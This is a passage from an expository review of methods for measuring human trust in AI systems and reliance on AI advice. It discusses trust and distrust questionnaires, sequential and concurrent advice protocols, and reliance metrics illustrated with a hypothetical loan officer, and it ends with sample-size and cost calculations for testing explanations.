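Separate scores for trust and distrust distinguish people who score low on both from people who score high on both, but they don't show why people answered as they did. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that low scores on both can mean that someone doesn't know enough about the system to trust or distrust it. High scores on both can mean that someone has seen it do well and badly, such as a chatbot that writes good poems but gets scientific references wrong. They may also come from a participant who stopped reading the questions and answered 7 throughout.

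*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* defends the combined score. Its researchers gave 270 people written descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Another 270 read about systems that differed in integrity. Combined scores were much higher for the better systems in every comparison. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system, even after the researchers controlled for its quality and for people's general tendency to trust machines.

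The combined score is useful for some purposes. The CSIRO researchers also found two factors, but they argue that the scale's high alpha of 0.94 indicates that the items measure something similar. This argument is weak because alpha shows that a total is consistent, and a consistent total can still combine two different things. The alphas and correlation that Scharowski and colleagues report imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all 12 items, yet one factor fitted those data badly. Even two unrelated sets of six items would have a combined alpha of 0.82 if the items within each set correlated at 0.6.

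### Is distrust more than low trust?

The case for treating distrust as separate from trust is partly theoretical. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) traces it to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who associated trust with calm and distrust with stronger, negative emotions. On this view, people who trust a system set aside possible bad outcomes and take a risk, while people who distrust it focus on those outcomes and protect themselves. A loan officer with little trust in the model might ignore it, whereas one who actively distrusts it might check every recommendation for harm.

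Some evidence that trust and distrust are distinct constructs comes from other fields. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) cites studies of online banking and online shopping in which the two coexisted. In research on automation, a 2008 validation of Jian's scale found two related factors, and Scharowski and Perrig report similar preliminary results for AI. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale* reports that a two-factor model also fit best in samples of 310 and 508 Chinese adults.

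The main objection is that the second factor may be an effect of wording. In Jian's scale, every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive, so any difference in how people answer negative items will look like a difference between distrust and trust. Scharowski and Perrig describe several ways this can happen:

- Careless respondents give the same answer throughout and don't notice that the meaning has reversed. In one study, 10% of respondents doing this was enough to distort the factors.
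- Careful respondents may not see a negative word as the opposite that the researchers had in mind.
- People with no strong opinion may choose answers near the middle, and so mildly agree with both kinds of item.

The System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, also seemed to have two factors, one for positive items and one for negative ones. Two researchers who studied it still recommended a single score, because no theory of usability explained the split. Scharowski and Perrig reply that theory does support a split between trust and distrust. That's a fair point, but the positive and negative wording of the items could still explain the two factors.

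Repeating the study with the same items can't settle the matter either. A translation keeps the items' positive and negative wording, so the Chinese result could have the same cause as the American one.

Scharowski and colleagues' strongest evidence that distrust isn't simply the reverse of trust comes from emotions. If it were, each emotion would correlate equally strongly with both, but with opposite signs. Instead, positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. Luhmann's account would predict this pattern, but it would also be expected if some people tend to give high answers to everything, because that habit strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones.

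The usual examples of trust and distrust existing together are a weaker argument for scoring them separately than they seem. Scharowski and Perrig describe someone who trusts a language model to write an email but not to generate code. That person has different attitudes to two tasks, which a scale with a single dimension could capture if the researcher asked about each task separately. The better argument is that someone who has only just encountered a system might neither trust nor distrust it.

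Researchers could test this more directly by varying the wording, adding items such as "I am not confident in the system" and "I am not wary of the system". If the answers grouped by subject, with confidence items in one group and wariness items in the other, the distinction between confidence and wariness would probably be real. If they grouped by whether agreement favored the system, the wording would be a better explanation.

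Until someone does this, reporting both scores is safer whichever side is right, because readers can calculate the combined score from the separate ones but can't recover the separate scores from the combined one.

### Results for Hoffman's scale

The same participants also answered Hoffman's eight items. The published version of *To Trust or Distrust AI* reports the results only in its supplementary materials, but the earlier draft discusses them in detail. Hoffman's scale did better than Jian's. A single-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.073, slightly over the limit of 0.06, but its SRMR of 0.021 and CFI of 0.986 were good. The model still fit when the researchers tested each video separately, although the RMSEA was 0.089 for the good chatbot.

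Average scores, out of 5, were 3.55 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one, and 3.14 and 1.65 for the two cars. The draft therefore recommends the scale as a single-score measure of trust. This evidence is much better than that for Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, which was tested by eight volunteers, but it comes from people who watched an AI system and received no explanation from it.

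The scale has only one negative item, which is too few to identify a separate distrust factor. The good fit therefore doesn't show that trust and distrust are the same construct. According to the draft, the scale also can't measure justified distrust of a bad system.

Hoffman's scale and the trust items of Jian's scale correlated at 0.93, so in this study they ranked people almost the same way. A researcher who wants only a trust score could use either. One who expects an explanation to make people suspicious of a faulty model would do better with Jian's scale, which has five distrust items.

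### Short scales and scales for one purpose

Single questions are common partly because a 12-item questionnaire interrupts whatever people are doing. Hoffman and colleagues describe a minimal scale by Adams and colleagues on which people report whether they trust a system and whether they are prepared to rely on it, with space to comment on each answer. The comments are useful because a number alone doesn't show how the person understood the question. Researchers can't check the internal consistency of a single item, and they can't easily compare results if every team writes its own question.

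As a compromise, the CSIRO team selected the three items from Jian's scale that worked best: confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and being able to trust it. In two further studies with 362 people in total, the short version distinguished good assistants from bad ones and predicted people's intentions about as well as all 12 items did. Its alpha was 0.97. The short version suits studies that measure trust repeatedly, but all three items are positive, so it can't separate distrust from a lack of trust, and none of them mentions integrity.

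Other researchers think the general scales are too broad. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) doubt that people can meaningfully say whether a system giving health advice "behaves in an underhanded manner", as one of Jian's items asks. They also argue that most scales measure perceived trustworthiness, which is a judgment of the system, rather than trust, which is the user's own attitude to depending on it. For example, someone may consider a tool unproven and still feel comfortable following one piece of its advice.

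The items in their scale, TAIGHA, therefore refer to a particular piece of advice. Five measure trust and five measure distrust, and each set covers both thoughts and feelings. "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions" is a cognitive trust item, and "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account" is an affective distrust item.

The team used a language model to write 60 candidate items, and an automated procedure reduced them to 28. Ten experts rated the relevance of those 28, which left the final ten items, and 30 members of the public checked that the wording was clear. Next, 385 people in the UK each read about a patient's symptoms and decided whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or wait. They then read advice from an AI model, decided again and filled in the questionnaire.

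A two-factor model fitted well, with an RMSEA of 0.07, an SRMR of 0.03 and a CFI of 0.98. The RMSEA is within the limit of 0.08 that Kopka and colleagues used, but above the 0.06 that Scharowski and colleagues used. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.79 and the underlying factors at −0.84, so trust and distrust were closer to a single dimension here than on Jian's scale. The model had no separate factors for thoughts and feelings, so TAIGHA covers both but does not measure them separately.

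TAIGHA scores were somewhat more closely related to following the advice than scores on Jian's scale were. However, participants answered after making their final decision, and someone who has just followed advice has a reason to say they feel comfortable with it. Asking before the final decision would better test whether trust affects what people do, though the questions might then influence the decision.

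### When researchers change the items

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaire they use. The change is often small, such as replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence". But people judge the same technology differently depending on whether it is called an algorithm or AI, so changing even one word can affect the scores. Few researchers check whether the modified questionnaire still works.

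Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to a trust questionnaire in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. They compared two ways of explaining how good an image classifier was. Of 196 participants, 96 saw accuracy percentages and 100 also saw a map of the cases the classifier was uncertain about. The researchers measured trust with an 11-item German questionnaire, changing the subject of the items from the system to the explanation. A technical error removed one of the six trust items.

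Alpha was 0.729 for the five remaining trust items and 0.684 for the distrust items, well below the values in the other studies. (The paper also gives 0.788 for trust elsewhere.) The missing trust item can explain only a little of this. Restoring it would have raised the alpha for trust to about 0.76 if it had been as good as the others, and the distrust items had the lower alpha even though none were missing.

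The new wording is a more likely cause, although the translation or the participants could also have contributed. It makes sense to ask whether a machine's actions could have negative consequences, but Newen and colleagues asked this about "the actions of the explanation", which people may have interpreted in different ways.

Low reliability adds random error, which makes real differences harder to detect. Trust scores did not differ between the two groups. Distrust appeared slightly higher in the group with the map (p = 0.070). The researchers call this difference statistically significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With these measures, it's hard to tell whether the map made people suspicious or the difference was due to chance.

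The meaning of a trust score also depends on whether the items are about the explanation or the system. If a bar chart shows a loan officer that the bank's model treats missing credit records as zero years of credit, the officer might trust the chart more and the model less. Trust would then rise on a questionnaire about the explanation and fall on one about the system. Researchers have to decide which kind of trust they want to measure and word every item accordingly.

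### Whether the trust is deserved

Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only the user's attitude. An average trust score of 5.5 out of 7 could be too high for a model that is right 60% of the time and too low for one that is right 99% of the time.

Researchers can check whether trust is deserved by asking people to rate systems of known quality. Newen and colleagues described two classifiers to participants. The first had 99% accuracy in one test and 80% in another, while the second had 95% and 90%. The researchers considered the second one better because the large gap in the first one's results suggested that it had memorized its examples. Participants also rated the second one as more trustworthy, which matched the researchers' ranking.

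People could correctly trust the better classifier more and still trust both far too much. Newen and colleagues consider an exact match between trust and trustworthiness practically impossible to verify. A questionnaire can't show such a match, because nobody knows how many points on a trust scale an accuracy of 90% should correspond to.

The average trust score of 4.57 for Scharowski and colleagues' good chatbot has the same problem. The chatbot made no mistakes in the video, but the score could be too low for questions about mice and elephants, or too high for questions about medicine, which the video did not cover. When an explanation is of a faulty model, the best result might be lower trust and higher distrust. A researcher who did not know about the fault would report that the explanation had failed.

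## Measuring reliance on AI advice

Reliance is easier to judge than trust because researchers can check whether a person followed a recommendation and whether it was right. Reliance is still easy to misread, because people who follow the same amount of advice can make very different decisions, and researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance.

### Deciding with the advice or before it

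Researchers usually present advice in one of two ways. In the concurrent protocol, people see the case and the AI's advice together and make a single decision. In the sequential protocol, they decide alone, then see the advice, then make a final decision.

The concurrent protocol is closer to much everyday work, since a loan officer who opens an application will often find the model's score already on the screen. Researchers can record how often the officer's decisions match the advice, how many of the decisions are right and how long they take, but they can't tell what the officer would have decided alone. If the officer and the model both approve an application, the officer may have followed the advice or reached the same view independently. A comparison group without the model can show the average effect of the advice, but not which decisions it changed.

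The sequential protocol fills this gap by recording a first answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adopted it from psychological research on how people use human advisers. But giving a first answer may change what people do next. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their first guess, and note that many real decisions don't include one. People who have committed to an answer may defend it and so follow less advice. They may also study the case more closely, which could help them notice bad advice.

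Some evidence suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps. It seemed to help people who saw the model's formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues found that people who decided first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, although they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Studies in which people decide first may therefore overstate how well people would use AI advice in a workplace where it appears immediately.

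Neither protocol covers delegation, in which people let an AI act before they know what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both delegation and advice-taking among 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the AIs could answer on their own unless the team had muted them. On others, the team gave an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

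The teams handled visible advice well. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one from an AI in only 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to adopt a right one in 3.9%. Delegation was harder. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, but only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. This is a harsh standard, because the best moment depends on how the AI will answer later questions. Still, handling visible advice well is weak evidence that someone will know when to let an AI act alone.

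### One hundred loan applications

To compare the measures, suppose a loan officer judges 100 old applications for which researchers know the right decision. Without advice, the officer is right in 70 cases. The bank's model is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the model is right in 24, only the officer is right in 14, and both are wrong in 6. Since the only options are to approve or refuse, the officer and the model agree in 62 cases and disagree in 38.

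After seeing the advice, the officer keeps every answer that matches the model's. When the answers differ, the officer switches to the model's half the time, regardless of which is right. In these disagreements, the officer therefore corrects 12 mistakes, abandons 7 right answers and keeps another 7. The final decisions are right in 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 cases, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the model alone.

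The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Here it is 81%, but this overstates reliance, because 62 of those 81 matches would have happened without the model. The switch rate counts only the cases where the officer first disagreed with the advice. The officer switched in 19 of these 38 cases, or 50%. Researchers sometimes divide by all the decisions instead, which gives 19%, so a switch rate is hard to interpret unless they state the denominator.

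For numerical estimates, such as house prices, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first values a house at €300,000, sees the AI's estimate of €400,000 and settles on €350,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

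None of these three measures accounts for whether the advice was right. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person who follows it in 7, which gives an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows exactly the 7 correct recommendations, all 10 decisions are correct. If the person instead rejects 3 of the correct recommendations, only 4 decisions are correct.

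Accuracy alone can also mislead, because it can make explanations with very different effects on reliance look equally good. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow 30% of the advice instead of 50% but choose much better when to follow it. With the other, they follow 90% and choose as badly as possible.

Over-reliance and under-reliance do depend on whether the advice was right. The usual definitions are:

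over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice.

The model gives the loan officer wrong advice in 20 cases. The officer ends up with the same wrong answer in 13 of them, so over-reliance is 65%. The officer rejects the model's advice in 12 of the 80 cases where it is right, so under-reliance is 15%. These figures suggest that the officer defers far too much.

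But the officer had already made 6 of the 13 mistakes counted as over-reliance before seeing the advice. An officer who never saw the advice would still share those 6 mistakes with the model, and would score 30% for over-reliance.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice. They then calculate two shares:

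relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers corrected after right advice / all initially wrong answers that received right advice

relative self-reliance = initially right answers kept despite wrong advice / all initially right answers that received wrong advice.

The loan officer corrected 12 of 24 mistakes and kept 7 of 14 right answers, so both shares are 0.50. The table compares this officer with three others who have the same knowledge but treat the advice differently.

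| What the officer does when the model disagrees | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 62% | 70% |
| Switches half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 81% | 75% |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Switches only when the model is right | 1 | 1 | 86% | 94% |

Averaging the two shares would be a mistake, since the average is 0.50 for the first three officers even though their accuracy differs by up to 10 percentage points. The sum is more useful. It is 1 for anyone who switches equally often for good and bad advice, and higher for anyone who can tell them apart to some extent. By this test, the first three officers cannot tell good advice from bad. The most accurate of them is the one who always follows the model's advice, because the model is more accurate than the officers.

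The officer who switches half the time is right 75% of the time, while someone who ignored the applications and rejected 19 of the model's recommendations at random would be right about 69% of the time. The whole advantage comes from the officer's first answers. A concurrent study could not have revealed this, because researchers would see only the final decisions and wrongly conclude that the officer had some ability to spot bad advice.

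Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows how easily one of the two shares can be misread. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's advice. For half the participants, the advice included highlighted words that had influenced the AI. The researchers excluded one person from this group. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without the highlights and 69.5% with them.

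People kept 71.9% of their right answers, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. But they gave up the other 28.1%, almost the same as the 29.6% of wrong answers they corrected. Without highlights, they rarely changed their minds, whether the advice was good or bad. With highlights, they changed their minds 38.9% of the time when the advice was good and 30.5% when it was bad. The highlights may have helped people tell good advice from bad, but testing the two rates separately doesn't establish that the gap between them grew.

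*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also shows why researchers need both measures. Relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they showed only features, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Examples seem to have made people generally more willing to switch to the AI's answer, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

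*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports something similar for explanations in ordinary language. Adding them raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations for different types of data. But people followed both right and wrong advice more often with explanations, by about the same amount. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. If most of an AI's advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise an overall measure like this.

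In practice, each of the two shares also depends on only a small part of the data. In the loan example, only 14 of 100 applications count toward relative self-reliance. With 16 applications, about two would count, so an officer's score would almost always be 0, 0.5 or 1. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing reviews so that their AI, normally 86% accurate, was right in exactly half the cases. This gave them more wrong advice to study, but it also made the AI much less accurate than it would have been in ordinary use.

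People's skill also determines which cases count. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) counts a case toward relative AI reliance only if the person's first judgment was wrong and the advice was right. An expert's few mistakes are probably on harder cases than a beginner's, so a difference in their scores could reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as how each person treats advice.

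### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three views of what it means. Ten experiments took the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice. Under this view, people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. Another ten took the appropriateness view, Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which considers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. The other two took the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which is based on whether the technology influenced the person for better or worse.

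The table shows Raees and Papangelis's label for each combination of right and wrong answers and the number of cases for the loan officer who switches half the time.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
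| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
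| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

On the traditional view, the officer relies appropriately in 12 + 7 + 56 = 75 cases, which is also the number of correct decisions. With two options, following right advice or rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer, so the overall rate of appropriate reliance equals the officer's accuracy. The traditional view adds information beyond accuracy only when researchers report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

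The appropriateness view describes the officer's response to disagreement much better, but it discards 62 of the 100 cases, some of which could matter. A doctor whose wrong diagnosis matches the AI's may stop looking for alternatives, and the study would record no effect because the answer never changed. Gor and colleagues found a hint of this in their trivia matches. When one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

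The dominance view includes these cases, though it can't show that the AI influenced an answer that stayed the same. Its terms are also confusing, because correcting a mistake after good advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use "over-reliance" only for an error.

The 22 experiments have other limits. Twenty recruited novices, mostly laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers choose which advice will be wrong, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's. Thirteen experiments reported a measure of over-reliance, but only eight reported one of under-reliance. If researchers count over-reliance only when wrong advice changes an answer, a participant who rejects all advice gets a perfect score, so reporting that measure alone rewards excessive caution.

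Twenty of the 22 studies used the sequential protocol, at least in part. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so this count doesn't show that the field as a whole has adopted the protocol.

### How much is enough?

A description of someone's reliance does not say whether it is good enough. Schemmer and colleagues set the standard at complementary performance, meaning that the person with advice must be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. For the loan officers,

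final accuracy = 56 + 24 × relative AI reliance + 14 × relative self-reliance,

and the result has to exceed 80. The officer who always obeys reaches exactly 80 and fails.

This standard has odd consequences. An officer who corrects 23 of 24 mistakes but keeps only 2 of 14 right answers reaches 81% and passes, even though the model's wrong advice almost always misleads this officer. Another who keeps all 14 right answers but corrects only 9 mistakes reaches 79% and fails, despite never being misled. If a wrongly approved loan costs the bank far more than a wrongly refused one, the bank might well prefer the second officer. Schemmer and colleagues allow for this by saying that the required levels depend on the task, and that legal or ethical goals could set different ones.

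Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object more fundamentally to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, doing so counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. In another of their examples, two loan applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under that definition, following the advice would be appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

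Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and propose strategy-graded reliance as an alternative. Under their alternative, a person relies appropriately if they follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would, and otherwise use their own judgment. This is fairer to the person, but researchers have to decide what the person should have expected. If the loan officer knows only that the model is right more often than they are, always following it is the best strategy, and the 20 mistakes that result are not the officer's fault. If the officer also knows that the model treats missing credit records as zero years of credit, following it on those applications is a bad strategy.

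Some trivia teams kept a wrong answer because one AI agreed with it, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. But two of the three available opinions favored that answer, so siding with the majority may have been reasonable. To judge this, researchers would need to know how often such majorities were right, including when the team kept a correct answer.

### Following too often or at the wrong times

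Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's advice when it differs from their own first answer. They judge people's strategies by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it.

The method needs four scores. The baseline is what the ideal decision-maker would get by always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between them case by case. The third score is what the ideal decision-maker would get if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but free to choose the best cases in which to do so. The fourth is the real person's score.

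reliance loss = (benchmark − handicapped score) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (handicapped score − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

If the applications contain enough information to reveal which party is right in every disagreement, the baseline for the officer who switches half the time is 80 and the benchmark is 94. The ideal decision-maker would follow the model in 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%), whereas the officer followed it in 19. If limited to 19 switches, the ideal decision-maker would correct 19 mistakes and keep all 14 right answers, scoring 89. The officer scored 75. Reliance loss is (94 − 89)/14, or 0.36, and discrimination loss is (89 − 75)/14, or 1.00. Training this officer to follow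 the model a little more often would help less than teaching them to recognize its mistakes.

Now suppose the applications give no clue about which party is right. The ideal decision-maker would always follow the model, so the benchmark falls to 80. The officer's whole shortfall of 5 points then comes from following the model too rarely, and there is no discrimination loss because nobody could have chosen better. (The formulas no longer work because benchmark and baseline are equal, but the losses in points are still clear.)

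Either way, the officer follows the model less than they should. The traditional count suggests over-reliance instead, since 13 of the officer's 25 errors come from accepting wrong advice and 12 from rejecting right advice. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers have often blamed over-reliance when people do worse than the AI, even though these people would do better if they followed it more.

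Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

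In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had similar reliance loss to those who were shown a heatmap of influential words, but lower discrimination loss.

Under this method, an explanation derived from the case and the advice can only help real people get closer to the benchmark. It doesn't raise the benchmark, because the ideal decision-maker already makes full use of that information.

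The main difficulty is estimating the benchmark, because every hotel review is different and researchers can't observe how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the right answer to each case as knowable, which gives the highest possible benchmark. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore reflect mistakes that nobody could have avoided. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate of the benchmark and report that their conclusions held.

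The method also doesn't suit numerical estimates, because it assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, and with estimates they often settle on something in between. And it can't show whether someone followed bad advice because they overestimated the AI or underestimated themselves.

### Advice without a right answer

Over-reliance, under-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues' two shares and Guo and colleagues' losses all require a way to score the decision. Many people ask AI systems about personal and moral problems for which no agreed score exists. Researchers can still record whether people agree with the advice or change their minds, but they can't determine whether the resulting decision is correct.

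Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, compared advice with people's values instead. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows:

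- One recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend. It matched both the decision that the person's values favored and the reasons behind it.
- One recommended the party because going would strengthen the person's reputation. It matched only the decision.
- One recommended staying home because a lasting friendship doesn't require people to overextend themselves. It matched only the reasons.

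When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, the one that matched only their reasons received 40% of choices, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision received 31%, and the one that matched only their decision received 29%. Ranking the advisers by how often they agreed with participants' decisions would have put the most popular one last. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it appeals to something they care about.

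Another possible explanation is that some participants chose the adviser that agreed with what they already wanted to do. The researchers inferred the "favored" decision from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do, so someone who values friendship might still have wanted to stay home. Asking for a first decision, as in the sequential protocol, would help separate these explanations.

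Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would consult on new tasks, such as apologizing to someone or screening job candidates, and which they would let act for them. For the same tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time for consulting and 38% for acting. The preference for the adviser that matched only their reasons also disappeared. These choices were hypothetical, and participants did not see how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Even so, the results suggest that willingness to hear an AI's advice is a poor measure of willingness to let it act.

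Park and colleagues measured which advisers people preferred, not whether the advice was good for them. Researchers could get closer to measuring that by recording people's decisions and reasons before and after the advice, then asking some months later whether they still stood by their decisions. A person who no longer did might have relied on the AI too much. But someone might still stand by a decision because the advice had changed what they valued, and researchers would have to decide whether that counts as help.

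## Whether explanations improve decisions

When researchers know the right decision, they can test directly whether people decide better with an explanation. But it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice that comes with it.

### Four results to compare

A loan officer might be right 70% of the time alone, 75% of the time after seeing the bank model's recommendation, and 78% of the time when the bank adds a bar chart to each recommendation.

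| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 70% |
| Model alone | 80% |
| Officer with advice | 75% |
| Officer with advice and explanation | 78% |

The explanation adds 3 percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. Comparing only the first and last rows would show a gain of 8 points, but 5 of those come from the advice. Leaving out the second row would hide the fact that the model does better without the officer.

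*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Human augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than alone. The officer meets this standard, scoring 78% with the AI and 75% alone. Human-AI synergy, the paper's term for complementary performance, means that the combination beats both the person and the AI. The officer and the AI together don't meet this standard, because the AI alone scores 80%. That may not matter to the bank if the law requires a person to make the decision, because the bank can then choose only between the officer alone and the officer with the AI.

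For a fair comparison, researchers should randomly assign who sees the explanations and keep everything else the same, including the cases and the AI's mistakes. If the finished product will display the AI's confidence, both groups should see it. Fok and Weld list three results in which people given explanations did better than either people or the AI working alone, but so did people given only the AI's advice and a confidence score.

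Even a real gain of 3 points, to 78% accuracy, doesn't show that the officer has become better at judging the advice. The officer could achieve it by correcting three more mistakes per 100 applications without giving up any more right answers, or by switching to the model's answer in 80% of disagreements instead of half, regardless of who was right.

An explanation that only persuades can therefore improve decisions, though it can't raise this officer's accuracy above the model's 80%. If the model were right only 70% of the time, persuasion alone wouldn't improve the officer's decisions. So to test whether explanations improve judgment, researchers should use an AI about as accurate as the participants.

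### How many people a study needs

Small gains are hard to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the real effect is as large as they assume. To tell 75% from 78%, each group has to make about this many independent judgments:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.03² ≈ 3,130.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much single judgments vary, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Because that difference is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of judgments needed.

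Judgments by the same person aren't independent, since a skilled officer tends to be right more often than an unskilled one. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's judgments are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (complete resemblance). With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many judgments as it would if they were independent, or about 6,100 judgments from 305 people in each group. Comparing advice with and without explanations would take about 610 people, or 915 with a third group that gets no advice.

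Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which had an average of 309 participants each across all conditions (standard deviation 274). Under the assumptions above, a study that divided 309 people between two groups would detect a real gain of 3 points only about half the time, and a study with three groups would detect it just over a third of the time. A single study of this size that finds no significant benefit is therefore weak evidence that the explanation doesn't work.

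Researchers need fewer participants if each person works both with and without explanations, but practice or habits from the first half may affect the second. Adding participants can't make up for having too few cases. If everyone judges the same 20 applications, the result may depend on those particular applications.

### Time, effort and costly mistakes

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight and leaves out the time spent avoiding them. If reading the bar chart takes 30 seconds, the officer spends an extra 50 minutes on 100 applications and makes three fewer mistakes, which is about 17 minutes per mistake avoided. That would be worthwhile for loans but not for sorting junk mail.

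The kind of mistake can matter more than the number. Suppose a wrongly approved loan costs the bank $10,000 and a wrongly refused one costs $1,000. Without the charts, the officer makes 25 mistakes, of which 10 are wrong approvals, at a total cost of $115,000. With the charts, the officer makes 22 mistakes, but 13 are wrong approvals, so the total cost rises to $139,000 even though accuracy improves.

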